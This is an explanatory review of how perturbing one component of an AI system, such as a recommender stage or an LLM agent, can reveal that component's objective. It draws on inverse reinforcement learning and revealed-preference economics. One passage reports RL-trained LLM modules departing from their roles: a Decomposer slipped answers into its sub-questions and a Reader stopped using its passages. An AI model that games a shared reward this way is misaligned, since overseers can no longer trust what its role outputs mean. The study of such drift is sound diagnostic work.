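# How perturbing one component of an AI system can identify its objective

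## What does it mean to identify the objective of one component?

Many AI systems consist of several components that pass work to one another. One component may list options while another chooses among them, or several language models may take different roles in a task. Each component makes its own choices, which may serve a different goal from that of the whole system. Identifying a component's objective means determining which goal its choices serve, based on how it behaves under known conditions. This matters because a system can score well while one of its components has a goal its designers never intended, and the difference may show only when conditions change.

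No single literature covers the subject, and most of the formal results come from two fields. One is inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. The other is the economics of choice, where researchers infer preferences from how purchases respond to prices. Little of this work was about parts of AI systems, so its results often apply to them only by analogy.

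### Two modular systems

Recommender systems are the clearest example of a proposer and a selector. YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest all use a two-stage design. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) describes how several fast "nominators" search a large pool of items and propose a few candidates, from which a slower but more accurate "ranker" picks what the user will see. The ranker cannot choose an item that no nominator proposed.

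The two stages may well have separate objectives. According to *Unifying Generative Recall and Multi-Objective Ranking in a Single Decoder-Only Sequence* (2026), engineers usually optimise the proposing stage and the ranking stage for different targets. But different scores are weak evidence of different objectives. *UniRec* (2026) points out that the best scoring formula for each stage may differ even when the underlying objective is the same, because the stages handle different candidate sets under different compute budgets.

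Teams of language models divide labour by role. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) built two such teams in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*. In one, a Decomposer receives a question with supporting passages and splits it into sub-questions, which a much smaller model, the Solver, answers in order. In the other, one model writes a search query, a fixed search tool fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a Reader answers yes or no based on that passage. The roles in such teams are usually written in the prompts. For example, the selector agent in *AgenticSciML* (2025), a multi-agent system for scientific machine learning, is prompted to pick the top solutions from a pool of candidates and to include one or two "interesting failures with fixable issues".

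### The basic terms

A *component*, such as the ranker or the Decomposer, is a part of an AI system that has its own inputs and outputs and that an experimenter can change separately from the rest. A component's *objective* is the ranking or reward function that its choices serve, given the information and actions available to it. The objective need not be written anywhere inside the component.

A component's *decision procedure* (some papers call it a planner) is the method, good or bad, that it uses to turn its objective into choices. In experiments by Hron and colleagues, some components choose the item with the highest estimated reward, while others add a bonus for items whose reward is still uncertain, to learn more about them. Both kinds of component aim for the same reward but often choose different items.

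*Passive observation* means recording behaviour without changing anything in the system. A log of recommendations is passive observation, no matter how many years it covers. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to one component's information, compute budget or action set (the options available to it).

### Contribution, job and objective

People who ask what a component "does" may mean how much it adds to the output, what task its designer or caller gave it, or what objective its choices serve. These three questions can have completely different answers.

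Take contribution first. Hron and colleagues measure it through regret, the reward that a system loses by failing to choose the best item. For a single recommendation,

regret = (best item overall − best item on the shortlist) + (best item on the shortlist − item chosen),

where each item stands for its reward. The nominators answer for the first bracket and the ranker for the second. A nominator needs no sensible objective to do well by this measure. In the Amazon data that the researchers used, about one item in ten earns the full reward, so ten nominators picking at random from separate pools will put forward at least one such item with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. In some 65% of rounds their regret is zero, although their choices serve nothing at all.

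Contribution also depends on how the analyst measures it. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, define the contribution of agent *i* as a weighted average of changes in the team's score:

φᵢ = Σ wᵢ(S) [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)].

Here S is the set of other agents to which the analyst has already applied some intervention, such as removing them or swapping the underlying model, ν is the team's expected score, and the sum runs over the possible sets S. The analyst chooses the intervention, the weights w and the score, and these choices greatly affect the result. On a medical consulting team, researchers replaced the agents' models one at a time and found that the ranking of agents almost reversed between a test of diagnostic accuracy and a test of ethical reasoning. Replacing the Specialist lowered accuracy slightly and raised the ethics score by 0.06, while replacing the Safety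 Reviewer lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08. In an office-work benchmark, two agents held the same role and the second added nothing to the first, so removing either one alone would make it look worthless. That result would reflect the agents' redundancy and would not identify the objective their choices serve.

These experiments perturb one component at a time, but they record the team's score. To identify a component's objective, an experiment has to record what the perturbed component itself chooses.

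A component's job, by contrast, is set by whoever designed or called it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example where the job depends on parts of the system that the component has no access to. A program for moving objects into storage must at one point grip an object B. A subroutine suggests plans, and a loop runs them until the program is gripping B. The subroutine suggests turning on the radio and then gripping B. The variable names and the loop both indicate that its job is to produce plans that end with B in the gripper, and by that standard turning on the radio is unnecessary. If a cost function higher up in the program counts steps, the subroutine is doing its job badly. If there is no such cost and the wider system also has the goal of having the radio on, the same plan is a good one. The subroutine's code and suggestions are the same in both cases, and it never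 receives the full criteria, so someone who studied only the subroutine could not tell whether it was doing its job well.

Designers can also give a component a job that harms the whole system. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) considers proposers that engineers judge by a retrieval score alone. Such a proposer may score well by shortlisting popular items while leaving out rarer ones that the ranker would have turned into more engagement. Chapagain proves that when the first-stage score does not account for what the ranker will do with the shortlist, the loss can be as large as the whole range of the reward.

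A component's objective can drift away from its job during training. Cao and colleagues trained their two teams by reinforcement learning with a single reward, for a correct final answer. Accuracy rose in both teams, but the Decomposer began to write answers into its sub-questions, and the share of sub-questions containing the correct answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60. When the researchers added a penalty that held the Decomposer to its role, 86% of the apparent gain disappeared. To test the Reader, they swapped its passage for one that implied the opposite answer and checked whether its answer changed to match. The Reader's accuracy on this test fell from 0.86 to 0.54 during training. A Reader that ignored passages altogether would score 0.506.

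The trained Decomposer failed at its assigned job but was responsible for most of the improvement. It is harder to say what objective its choices now serve. A Decomposer that served the accuracy of the final answer would insert answers for a weak Solver, but so would one that had only learned to name the likeliest entity, whether or not this helped. The insertion rate is evidence that the assigned job does not fully explain the Decomposer's choices, but it does not distinguish between these two alternatives.

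Agents can also err in the opposite direction, by sticking to their job in a way that makes them contribute less to the team. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that put a role objective, such as retrieving evidence, above the team's goal. These agents spend resources on steps that look reasonable locally but do little to finish the task.

### Identification is not estimation

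An objective is *identified* when unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. This differs from estimation, which concerns how precisely a given amount of data determines a quantity. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same data in every condition observed. In that case, more data from the same conditions cannot distinguish between them.

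In a made-up example, item A has a 30% chance of a click and an average viewing time of 10 minutes, item B has a 20% chance and 6 minutes, and item C has a 10% chance and 12 minutes. The proposer offers only A and B, and the selector picks A about 90% of the time. A thousand records are enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, and a million to within 0.06 of a point. Neither log is enough to tell whether the selector favours clicks or viewing time, because A beats B on both. If the proposer instead offers A and C, a selector that favours clicks will lean towards A, and one that favours viewing time will lean towards C. Repeating this new shortlist often enough to average out the noise would show which of the two the selector favours.

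The passage swap by Cao and colleagues relies on the same logic. When the passage and the Reader's memory agree, the Reader gives the same answers whichever one it follows.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ambiguities an experiment can remove. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward on arriving at each. They assume that it acts optimally. In the most favourable version of the problem, the observer sees the agent's complete policy, meaning the action it would take in every state. Many reward functions still fit that policy, and more data from the same environment could not rule any of them out.

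Some of the ambiguity cannot be removed. If R is a reward function, then αR + c, with α any positive number and c any constant, leads to the same optimal behaviour as R in every environment. With a discount factor γ, which shrinks each later reward by a constant ratio, adding c to every state's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every course of action. Multiplying by α multiplies every value by the same factor, so the best course of action stays the best. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second. Amin and Singh call such rewards behaviourally equivalent, and they require a method to find the right reward only up to this scaling and shift.

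Amin and Singh also do not require a correct answer when the true reward is the same in every state. Such a reward makes all behaviour optimal, so no series of experiments can exclude it. An agent with that reward may happen to act just like an agent with a definite goal.

The decision procedure partly determines how much of the ambiguity can be removed. Cao and colleagues define a "role utility" for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the logarithm of its probability under the role prompt minus the logarithm of its probability under a neutral prompt. As in the maze, adding a constant to every token's utility doesn't change the probabilities, but doubling every utility would exaggerate the role prompt's effect on them. If a component chooses at random according to such probabilities, an observer who knows how much randomness to expect can infer the scale of its utility.

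The remaining ambiguity comes from the particular experiment. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a walled grid takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Only x may carry a reward, or another square, y, may carry a smaller one, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent's complete policy in this grid fits both explanations, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which constrains the relative sizes of the two rewards. If the experimenter can choose environments freely, Amin and Singh's algorithm can remove this kind of ambiguity to any desired precision.

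Applying their maze example to a component is an analogy in which the rest of the AI system takes the place of the walls. The analogy needs some care because a component may choose badly, unlike the optimal agent in the maze, and because other components may react to the change.

### Three kinds of perturbation

Some existing software lets an experimenter change one component at a time. In Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, a main model can delegate work to "subagents", each with its own context window (the text the model can draw on). A subagent's definition can set its instructions, tools, effort level and maximum number of turns. The instructions are the riskiest of these to change, because a new prompt may also change the objective.

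A perturbation can change the information a component has when it chooses, as swapping the passage did for the Reader. It can change the compute budget, and so how much work the component can do before it must choose, for instance through a lower effort level or a tighter limit on turns. It can also add or remove options from the action set, as when the proposer puts item C on the selector's shortlist.

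## Why is watching the system not enough?

Watching a system is generally not enough to identify a component's objective, though it is easier than perturbing the system and less likely to break anything. A log records what the component chose, but however long it is, it doesn't show how well the component chooses, how many goals it trades off against each other, or what it would choose if its partners behaved differently.

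### Any goal fits any behaviour

The most general obstacle is that the observer does not know the component's decision procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might infer a person's goals from behaviour, but their main proofs use nothing specific to people. They give the observer more than any log could provide. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and so can already predict every action. What remains unknown is the combination of goal and decision procedure behind the policy. If p is a decision procedure that takes in a reward function R and returns a policy, then the pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π when

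p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some p satisfies this equation. The proof simply lets p return π whatever reward it receives. A selector that nearly always picks the item with the most clicks could therefore be trying to maximise clicks, viewing time or the number of vowels in the title, if the analyst may assume that it pursues its goal badly enough.

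Observing the component in new environments does not remove this ambiguity. Amin and Singh could rule out rival rewards by moving the walls of a maze because they assumed an optimal agent. Without that assumption, p can return the observed behaviour for every maze, old or new.

This matters to anyone who acts on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to point out that a helper who knows nothing about the true reward has no safe policy. For any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

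The obvious reply is that a decision procedure which ignores its own goal is a contrived explanation, and that we should prefer simpler ones. To examine this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy π:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the decision procedure returns π regardless of the reward. This component wants nothing.
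- The reward is 1 for whichever action π takes in each state and 0 for every other action, and the decision procedure picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This component wants to do exactly what it does.
- The reward is −1 for whichever action π takes and 0 for every other action, and the decision procedure picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This component dislikes everything it does and does it anyway.

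Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to build any of these absurd pairs. Every compatible pair produces the policy when p is applied to R, so a program that describes the true pair needs only a few more lines to describe an absurd one. The true pair therefore cannot be simpler than the absurd pairs by more than a small constant.

This argument works only if short programs can express the few operations involved, as they can in ordinary programming languages. One could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name, but the designer would first have to know which pair is true.

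A fourth pair is more troubling because it looks less absurd. For any decision procedure p, define −p as the procedure that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, a selector that picks the item with the highest reward, where clicks raise the reward, behaves exactly like one that picks the item with the lowest reward, where clicks lower it. The second description adds only two minus signs, so we cannot separate them by preferring simpler descriptions either. But a helper who chose the wrong one would work directly against the component's goal.

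The sign-flipped pair also affects the earlier example in which the proposer offers items A and C instead of A and B. A has more clicks but less viewing time than C. If the selector leans towards A, it could favour clicks, or it could dislike clicks and reliably choose against its own preference. The new shortlist distinguishes clicks from viewing time only if we assume that the selector tends to pick what it favours.

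Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it remains when the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the complexity of the reward does not help, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limiting only the complexity of the decision procedure also fails, because picking the highest immediate reward takes only a few lines of code. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but an analyst could then use one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest.

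Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for people, the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number can shift what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Observers also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. This argument is qualitative and may not carry over to AI components. The true description of a ranker that sorts items by a stored score is about as short as the absurd ones, but simplicity still would not single it out.

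People judge each other's goals every day, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One of their examples shows what such an assumption does in an experiment. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call.

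We could separate these two explanations by perturbing Alice's information, for example by letting her see Bob's cards. If she wants the money, she will call when she is ahead and fold when she is behind, and if she wants to flatter Bob, she will do the reverse. But if she wants to flatter Bob and always does the opposite of what would flatter him, she will act as though she wants the money, whatever she sees. The experiment reveals her goal only if we assume that she more or less pursues what she wants. Experiments on components need a similar assumption, such as that more compute helps a component serve its objective.

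Another option is to read the decision procedure directly. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. We can tell from the code whether Alice is trying to win or lose, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

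### Any number of inner selves

A component may also serve several goals at once. A selector might weigh popularity, novelty and length differently on different shortlists. Economists have asked how much behaviour several goals could explain, using models in which one decision-maker has several "selves" or "rationales", each with its own ranking.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002), an observer sees what a person chooses from every subset of a set of options. If the person follows a single ranking, the choices satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that an option chosen from a set is still chosen after some of the other options are removed. When the choices break this rule, the observer can explain them with several rankings, as long as each choice is the best available option according to at least one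 of them. Kalai and colleagues work out how many rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices.

A small example shows how easily this succeeds. A selector picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {A, C}, and A when all three are available. The pairwise choices form a cycle, so no single ranking explains them, but two rankings together explain all four choices. A > C > B explains the first and last, and B > C > A explains the other two.

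The same construction works for any number of options n, using at most n − 1 rankings. When given the full list, the selector passes over at least one option, which we can call z. Each other option gets a ranking that places it first and z second. If the selector chooses an option other than z, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If it chooses z, some other option must have been missing from the list, and the ranking headed by that missing option explains the choice because z ranks highest among the options left. This account is therefore consistent with any record of choices.

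These data already go beyond passive observation, because an experimenter would normally have to add and remove options to see a choice from every subset. Even with these data, an analyst who assumes enough selves can explain any set of choices.

The problem usually remains even when a different self cannot take over for each list. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study a model in which the preferences of all the selves combine into each decision, and the researcher knows exactly how they combine. They prove that the model still typically has no testable implications unless the researcher restricts the number of selves.

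The number of selves needed to explain the behaviour grows in proportion to how irregular it is. In a 2012 working paper, Ambrus and Rozen measure the irrationality of choices by counting "mistakes". They show that, under an extra condition, scale-invariance, at most five selves per mistake are generically enough. A component that made ten mistakes would need no more than about fifty selves to make its behaviour look fully rational.

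Capping the number of selves makes the model testable again. With a cap of one, a single violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives refutes the model. Higher caps allow more patterns of choice but still exclude some if the set of options is large enough. Ambrus and Rozen therefore stress the need for reliable information about how many selves are involved.

AI systems are easier to study than people in one respect. An engineer can count the components in a pipeline and record each one's choices separately, so nobody has to guess how many parties contributed to a decision. No such count exists inside a single language model. Someone who claims that a model "balances several objectives" should therefore specify how many before looking at the data, because otherwise the claim will fit any data.

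### Averaging over a partner

Even if we know a component's decision procedure and that it has only one goal, passive observation can fail to identify that goal, because the component's choices may depend on what it expects from its partner.

For example, a component must either go ahead or wait, and it chooses before it sees whether its partner plays L or R. Waiting is worth 1. Under one hypothesis, going ahead is worth 2 if the partner plays L and 0 if it plays R. Under another, going ahead is worth 1 either way. If the partner plays L half the time, going ahead is worth 1 on average under both hypotheses, so the component behaves the same way under both. If the partner plays L 90% of the time, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 under the first hypothesis and still 1 under the second. A component that always takes the better option would go ahead every time under the first hypothesis.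 One that chooses randomly, with odds equal to the exponential of the difference in value, would go ahead about 69% of the time under the first and 50% under the second.

The problem arises when a component has to act before its partner's output is available. The Decomposer studied by Cao and colleagues writes its sub-questions before the Solver answers them, so the usefulness of a sub-question depends on an average over the Solver's possible answers. A ranker that receives the whole shortlist before it chooses has no such uncertainty about the nominators.

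Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the problem in general. They illustrate it with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In their version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. An observer sees both hunt stag every time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing alone. The observer can infer that each hunter likes stag at least as much as hare when the other hunts stag, but learns nothing about the situations that never occur. The table compares the first hunter's true rewards with another set that fits the observation equally well.

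| First hunter's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag (true rewards) | 3 | 0 |
| Hare (true rewards) | 0 | 1 |
| Stag (alternative rewards) | 2 | 0 |
| Hare (alternative rewards) | 0 | −1 |

If the partner switched to hare, the first hunter would also switch under the true rewards but keep hunting stag under the alternative. The log contains no information about which would happen.

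An agent that chooses somewhat randomly reveals more, because the frequencies of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. For a one-off game, the relation that Freihaut and Ramponi derive is

Σ_b ν(b) R(a, b) = λ log μ(a) + constant,

where μ(a) is how often the agent takes action a, ν(b) is how often its partner takes action b, and λ measures how random the agent is. The left-hand side is an average over the partner's actions. The observer can recover this average for each action, up to a shared constant, but not the separate rewards that went into it.

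Their stag hunt can be used to see how much this hides. In one equilibrium, the first hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let x be the first hunter's advantage from choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the same advantage when the partner hunts hare. The first hunter's behaviour gives one equation:

0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58.

The true values, 3 and −1, satisfy this up to rounding. So do x = y = 2.58, which would make stag the better choice whatever the partner did. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that both hunters have the same payoffs, and this gives them a second equation from the second hunter, whose partner chooses stag 78% of the time:

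0.78x + 0.22y = 2.14.

Together the equations give x ≈ 3 and y ≈ −1. Because we assume the hunters have equal payoffs, we can use the second hunter's record to infer how the first would behave with a different partner. We can rarely assume this about two components with different roles, so an experimenter would have to change the partner's behaviour instead.

Freihaut and Ramponi find one case where observation is enough. It requires a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a reward that splits into one part for each player's action, R(a, b) = f(a) + g(b). The observer can then recover the rewards up to an additive constant, because g(b) adds the same amount to all of the agent's actions and averaging over the partner loses no information about f. But the partner's behaviour then never affects which action is best, so the exception covers components whose choices have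 little to do with each other, where the averaging problem matters least.

### Choosing the partner's behaviour

An observer may not need to know the exact reward, only enough about it to deal with the agent successfully. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) show in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that a fixed partner can make even this impossible.

They study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The follower knows how likely each of the leader's actions is, and chooses action b with a probability proportional to

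exp(η Σ_a μ(a) r(a, b)),

where μ(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a, r is the follower's reward, and η is a positive number that is larger for a less random follower. The learner controls the leader, and wants to estimate r accurately enough to choose a good policy for it. If we apply this to an AI system by analogy, the follower is the component under study and the leader is a partner whose behaviour the experimenter can set.

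The central lemma relies on two games in which each player has two actions. Suppose η is 2 and the leader has always played its first action half the time. The follower's advantage from choosing b₁ over b₂ is q − ½ in one game and ½ − q in the other, where q is the probability that the leader plays its first action. Both advantages are zero at q = ½, so the follower chooses each action half the time in both games, and no amount of data from this play can distinguish them.

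The difference matters to a leader that earns 1 whenever the follower chooses b₁. The leader should always play its first action in the first game and never in the second. The right choice earns 0.73 on average and the wrong one 0.27, while staying at q = ½ earns 0.50. Bergerault and colleagues construct a pair of games like this for every fixed leader policy. They prove that no method that samples only from that policy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss stays below a threshold that depends only on η. This is a worst-case result. Some rewards can be recovered from a fixed policy, but a learner restricted to one policy cannot assume that it faces one of them.

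Their remedy is to choose the leader's policies for what they will reveal. They describe the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, so that the learner has to estimate d weights. After an initial set of preplanned trials, the learner repeats three steps:

1. It finds the weights that make all of the follower's past responses most likely.
2. It calculates which leader policy would tell it most about the weights that are still uncertain.
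3. It plays that policy, records the follower's response and updates its estimate.

With K such rounds, Bergerault and colleagues prove that the leader's loss is, with high probability, at most of the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that on the hardest games no method can do better than the order of √(d/K). Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. The guarantee requires a number of preplanned trials that grows exponentially with η and with the permitted size of the weights, but in the experiments the method worked about as well with few such trials or none.

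The main experiment simulates rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and the poachers respond by choosing among 23 locations. The researchers gave the poachers an objective that depended on each location's value and how much the patrols covered it. They compared their active method with methods that chose patrols at random and methods that learned from rangers who had already found their best patrol policy. For the rangers' original goal, the active method did about as well as the best of these. It had a clearer advantage when the researchers gave the rangers new goals and used the learned objective to plan for them without collecting more data.

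A second experiment shows why varying the partner at random may be inefficient. Only one of the leader's actions affects the follower's reward, and all the others earn the leader a safe reward of 0.75. That one action is the best because the follower's response earns the leader about 0.88, but the leader can learn this only by trying it. The active method soon concentrated on this informative action. Methods that picked policies at random learned much more slowly and fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

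The simulated followers obey the assumed formula exactly, and the learner uses the correct value of η. These experiments therefore show that choosing the partner's behaviour can solve the averaging problem when the decision procedure is known. They can't rule out the sign-flipped pair, −η and −r, because η and r appear in the formula only as a product, so a follower with that pair would respond identically to every policy the leader could try. The researchers rule it out by assuming, before they collect any data, that η is positive.

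## What corresponds to a price change inside an AI system?

Economists infer what people want from how their purchases change when prices change. A single purchase is consistent with almost any preferences. Several purchases at different prices can be inconsistent with each other, and when they aren't, they narrow down what the buyer might want. The components of an AI system don't buy anything, so an experimenter who borrows this method has to find something else that changes the terms of a choice in a known way.

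### When purchases contradict each other

In a made-up example, tea costs 1 a packet and coffee costs 2, and a buyer takes one tea and four coffees. Then the prices swap, and the buyer takes four teas and one coffee. The buyer spends 9 each time, but the other bundle would have cost only 6, leaving 3 for more tea or coffee. If the buyer prefers more to less, each bundle must be better than the other, so no stable preference can explain both choices.

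The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Let pₖ be the prices on occasion k, xₖ the bundle bought on that occasion, and pₖ·x the cost of a bundle x at those prices. The buyer reveals a preference for xₖ over another bundle xₛ if

pₖ·xₛ ≤ pₖ·xₖ,

because xₛ was affordable when the buyer chose xₖ. These preferences can form a chain, in which the buyer reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, for x₂ over x₃, and so on down to xₙ. GARP says that the buyer must never have chosen xₙ when x₁ was strictly cheaper.

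Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, shows that this is all there is to check. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the theorem as a method for inferring the objectives of machines. A finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, increasing in every good, makes each purchase the best one within its budget. Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers uₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of purchases,

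uₛ ≤ uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ).

Here uₖ is the utility of purchase k, and λₖ is the value of a little extra money on that occasion. A computer can search for these numbers by linear programming. If it finds them, the smallest value of uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(x − xₖ) over all k is a utility function that explains every purchase.

The theorem identifies a set of possible preferences, which may be large. Suppose the buyer had taken four teas and one coffee when tea was cheap, and one tea and four coffees when coffee was cheap, spending 6 each time. The other bundle would have cost 9 on both occasions, so there is no contradiction. If t is the amount of tea and c the amount of coffee, two utility functions that explain both purchases are

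min(t + 2c, 2t + c) and min(2t + 4c − 6, 2t + c).

But the two functions rank other choices differently. The function on the left ranks five teas above four and a half coffees (5 against 4.5), while the function on the right ranks them below (4 against 4.5). A purchase at a suitable third set of prices could rule out one of the functions.

The theorem assumes that the buyer wants more of everything and picks the best affordable bundle, and only these assumptions rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped pair. When a record violates GARP, the buyer's preference may have changed between purchases, or the buyer may have chosen badly.

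### Why more money is not enough

Changing the buyer's income while prices stay fixed can never produce a contradiction, as long as the buyer spends it all. At fixed prices, the buyer can reveal a preference for one purchase over another only if the preferred one cost at least as much. Spending therefore never rises along a chain of revealed preferences from x₁ to xₙ, so x₁ cannot be strictly cheaper than xₙ, as a contradiction would require.

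Suppose the price of tea stays at 1 and the price of coffee at 2. A buyer with 9 to spend takes only coffee, and the same buyer with 12 takes only tea. The utility function t + 2c explains both choices because it assigns every bundle a value equal to its cost. All bundles that use up the budget are then equally good, so the same function would explain any other purchases at these prices. A change in relative prices makes some bundles affordable and puts others out of reach, so the buyer can face a previously rejected bundle again with different alternatives.

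The size of relative price changes affects whether a test can detect violations of utility maximisation. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) reanalysed a laboratory experiment that varied prices widely enough to detect them. The standard test rejected utility maximisation for most subjects. Aguiar and Kashaev could no longer reject it when they allowed for subjects misperceiving prices, with errors that averaged out to zero, but they still strongly rejected it when they instead allowed only for mistakes in carrying out the intended choice.

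The same ambiguity would arise with a component that misreads its instructions or chooses partly at random. A few contradictory choices would not show that it lacks a stable objective, and the conclusion could depend on whether the experimenter attributed the contradictions to its inputs or its outputs.

### One household, two preferences

A group can violate GARP even if every member is consistent. Suppose the tea and coffee in the contradictory example were for a couple, Ann and Bob, and that Ann drinks only tea and Bob only coffee. At the old prices, they spent 1 of the 9 on Ann's tea and 8 on Bob's coffee. At the new prices, they spent 8 on tea and 1 on coffee. Ann and Bob each got as much of their drink as their share would buy, so neither was inconsistent. The household looks inconsistent because the division of money changed along with the prices.

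Aguiar and Kashaev found a similar difference in a survey of Spanish households. After allowing for errors in reported spending, they could not reject a model in which people plan consistently over time for people living alone, but they rejected it for couples. They suggest that the couples' inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences.

The standard way to model this is the collective household model, which Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, review. It assumes that the household's decisions are efficient, meaning that no other affordable outcome would make one member better off without making another worse off. A couple then acts as if it maximised

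μ_A(p, y) U_A + μ_B(p, y) U_B

within its budget, where U_A and U_B are Ann's and Bob's utilities, p the prices and y the couple's income. The weights μ_A and μ_B describe the balance of power. If they never changed, the couple would behave like a single buyer. They may well depend on prices, for instance because a higher wage, which is the price of leisure, strengthens one partner's hand.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations*, derived a test of this model that needs only the household's total purchases. It uses the Slutsky matrix S, which records how demand for each good responds to each price once income is adjusted to offset the change in purchasing power. For a single buyer this matrix is symmetric. After the adjustment, a small rise in the price of tea changes demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes demand for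 tea. For an efficient household of H members,

S = Σ + R,

where Σ is symmetric and R has rank at most H − 1. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. For a couple, R has the form uvᵀ, where v lists how each price shifts the balance of power and u how each purchase responds to that shift. Prices can move the balance in only one dimension, so they can disturb the symmetry only in this restricted way.

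To run the test, an economist subtracts the transpose of S from S, which cancels the symmetric part. The result should be zero for a single buyer and have a rank of at most two for a couple. The test is informative only if the household buys more kinds of goods than it has members.

In the studies that Chiappori and Ekeland review, researchers strongly rejected symmetry for families of several people but not for people living alone, and they did not reject the weaker condition for couples. These results support the model, and the rank can help estimate how many people take part in decisions. But the test does not identify what Ann or Bob wants. Passing it also does not prove that a couple is efficient, because couples who do not cooperate can produce a similar pattern.

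### Exclusive goods

A companion analysis, Chiappori and Ekeland's *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (2005), works out when the members' preferences can also be recovered. The observer knows exactly what the household buys at every set of prices in some range, but not who consumes what. Without further assumptions this is not enough, because the same purchases are consistent with a household that shares everything and with one that shares nothing.

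Even if the observer knows that Ann and Bob share everything, many pairs of preferences fit. Replace Ann's utility with U_A − εU_B and Bob's with U_B − εU_A, where ε is a small positive number. Each now slightly resents the other's enjoyment. But Ann's original utility is a positive combination of the two new ones:

U_A = [(U_A − εU_B) + ε(U_B − εU_A)] / (1 − ε²).

The same is true of Bob's. So any outcome that was better for both resentful partners would also have been better for both original partners. Whatever was efficient for the original couple is therefore efficient for the resentful one, and we can't tell from the purchases how much resentment there is.

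An exclusive good, one that only a single member cares about, removes this ambiguity. Suppose the couple share heating and books, but only Ann cares about tea and only Bob about coffee. The utility U_A − εU_B falls when Bob has more coffee, so it can't be Ann's. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that, with one exclusive good for each member and any number of other goods, all shared, the household's demand generically identifies both members' preferences. The exceptions are cases in which the weights satisfy one particular differential equation. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can break it, so such cases would be a coincidence.

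The result assumes efficiency, smooth demand, and enough price variation to trace out that demand. It also assumes that the economist already knows which goods are exclusive. When the other goods are private, the economist can recover Ann's share of the money only up to an amount that depends on the prices of the non-exclusive goods, and different amounts imply different preferences. But the economist can still tell whether a given price change leaves Ann better or worse off.

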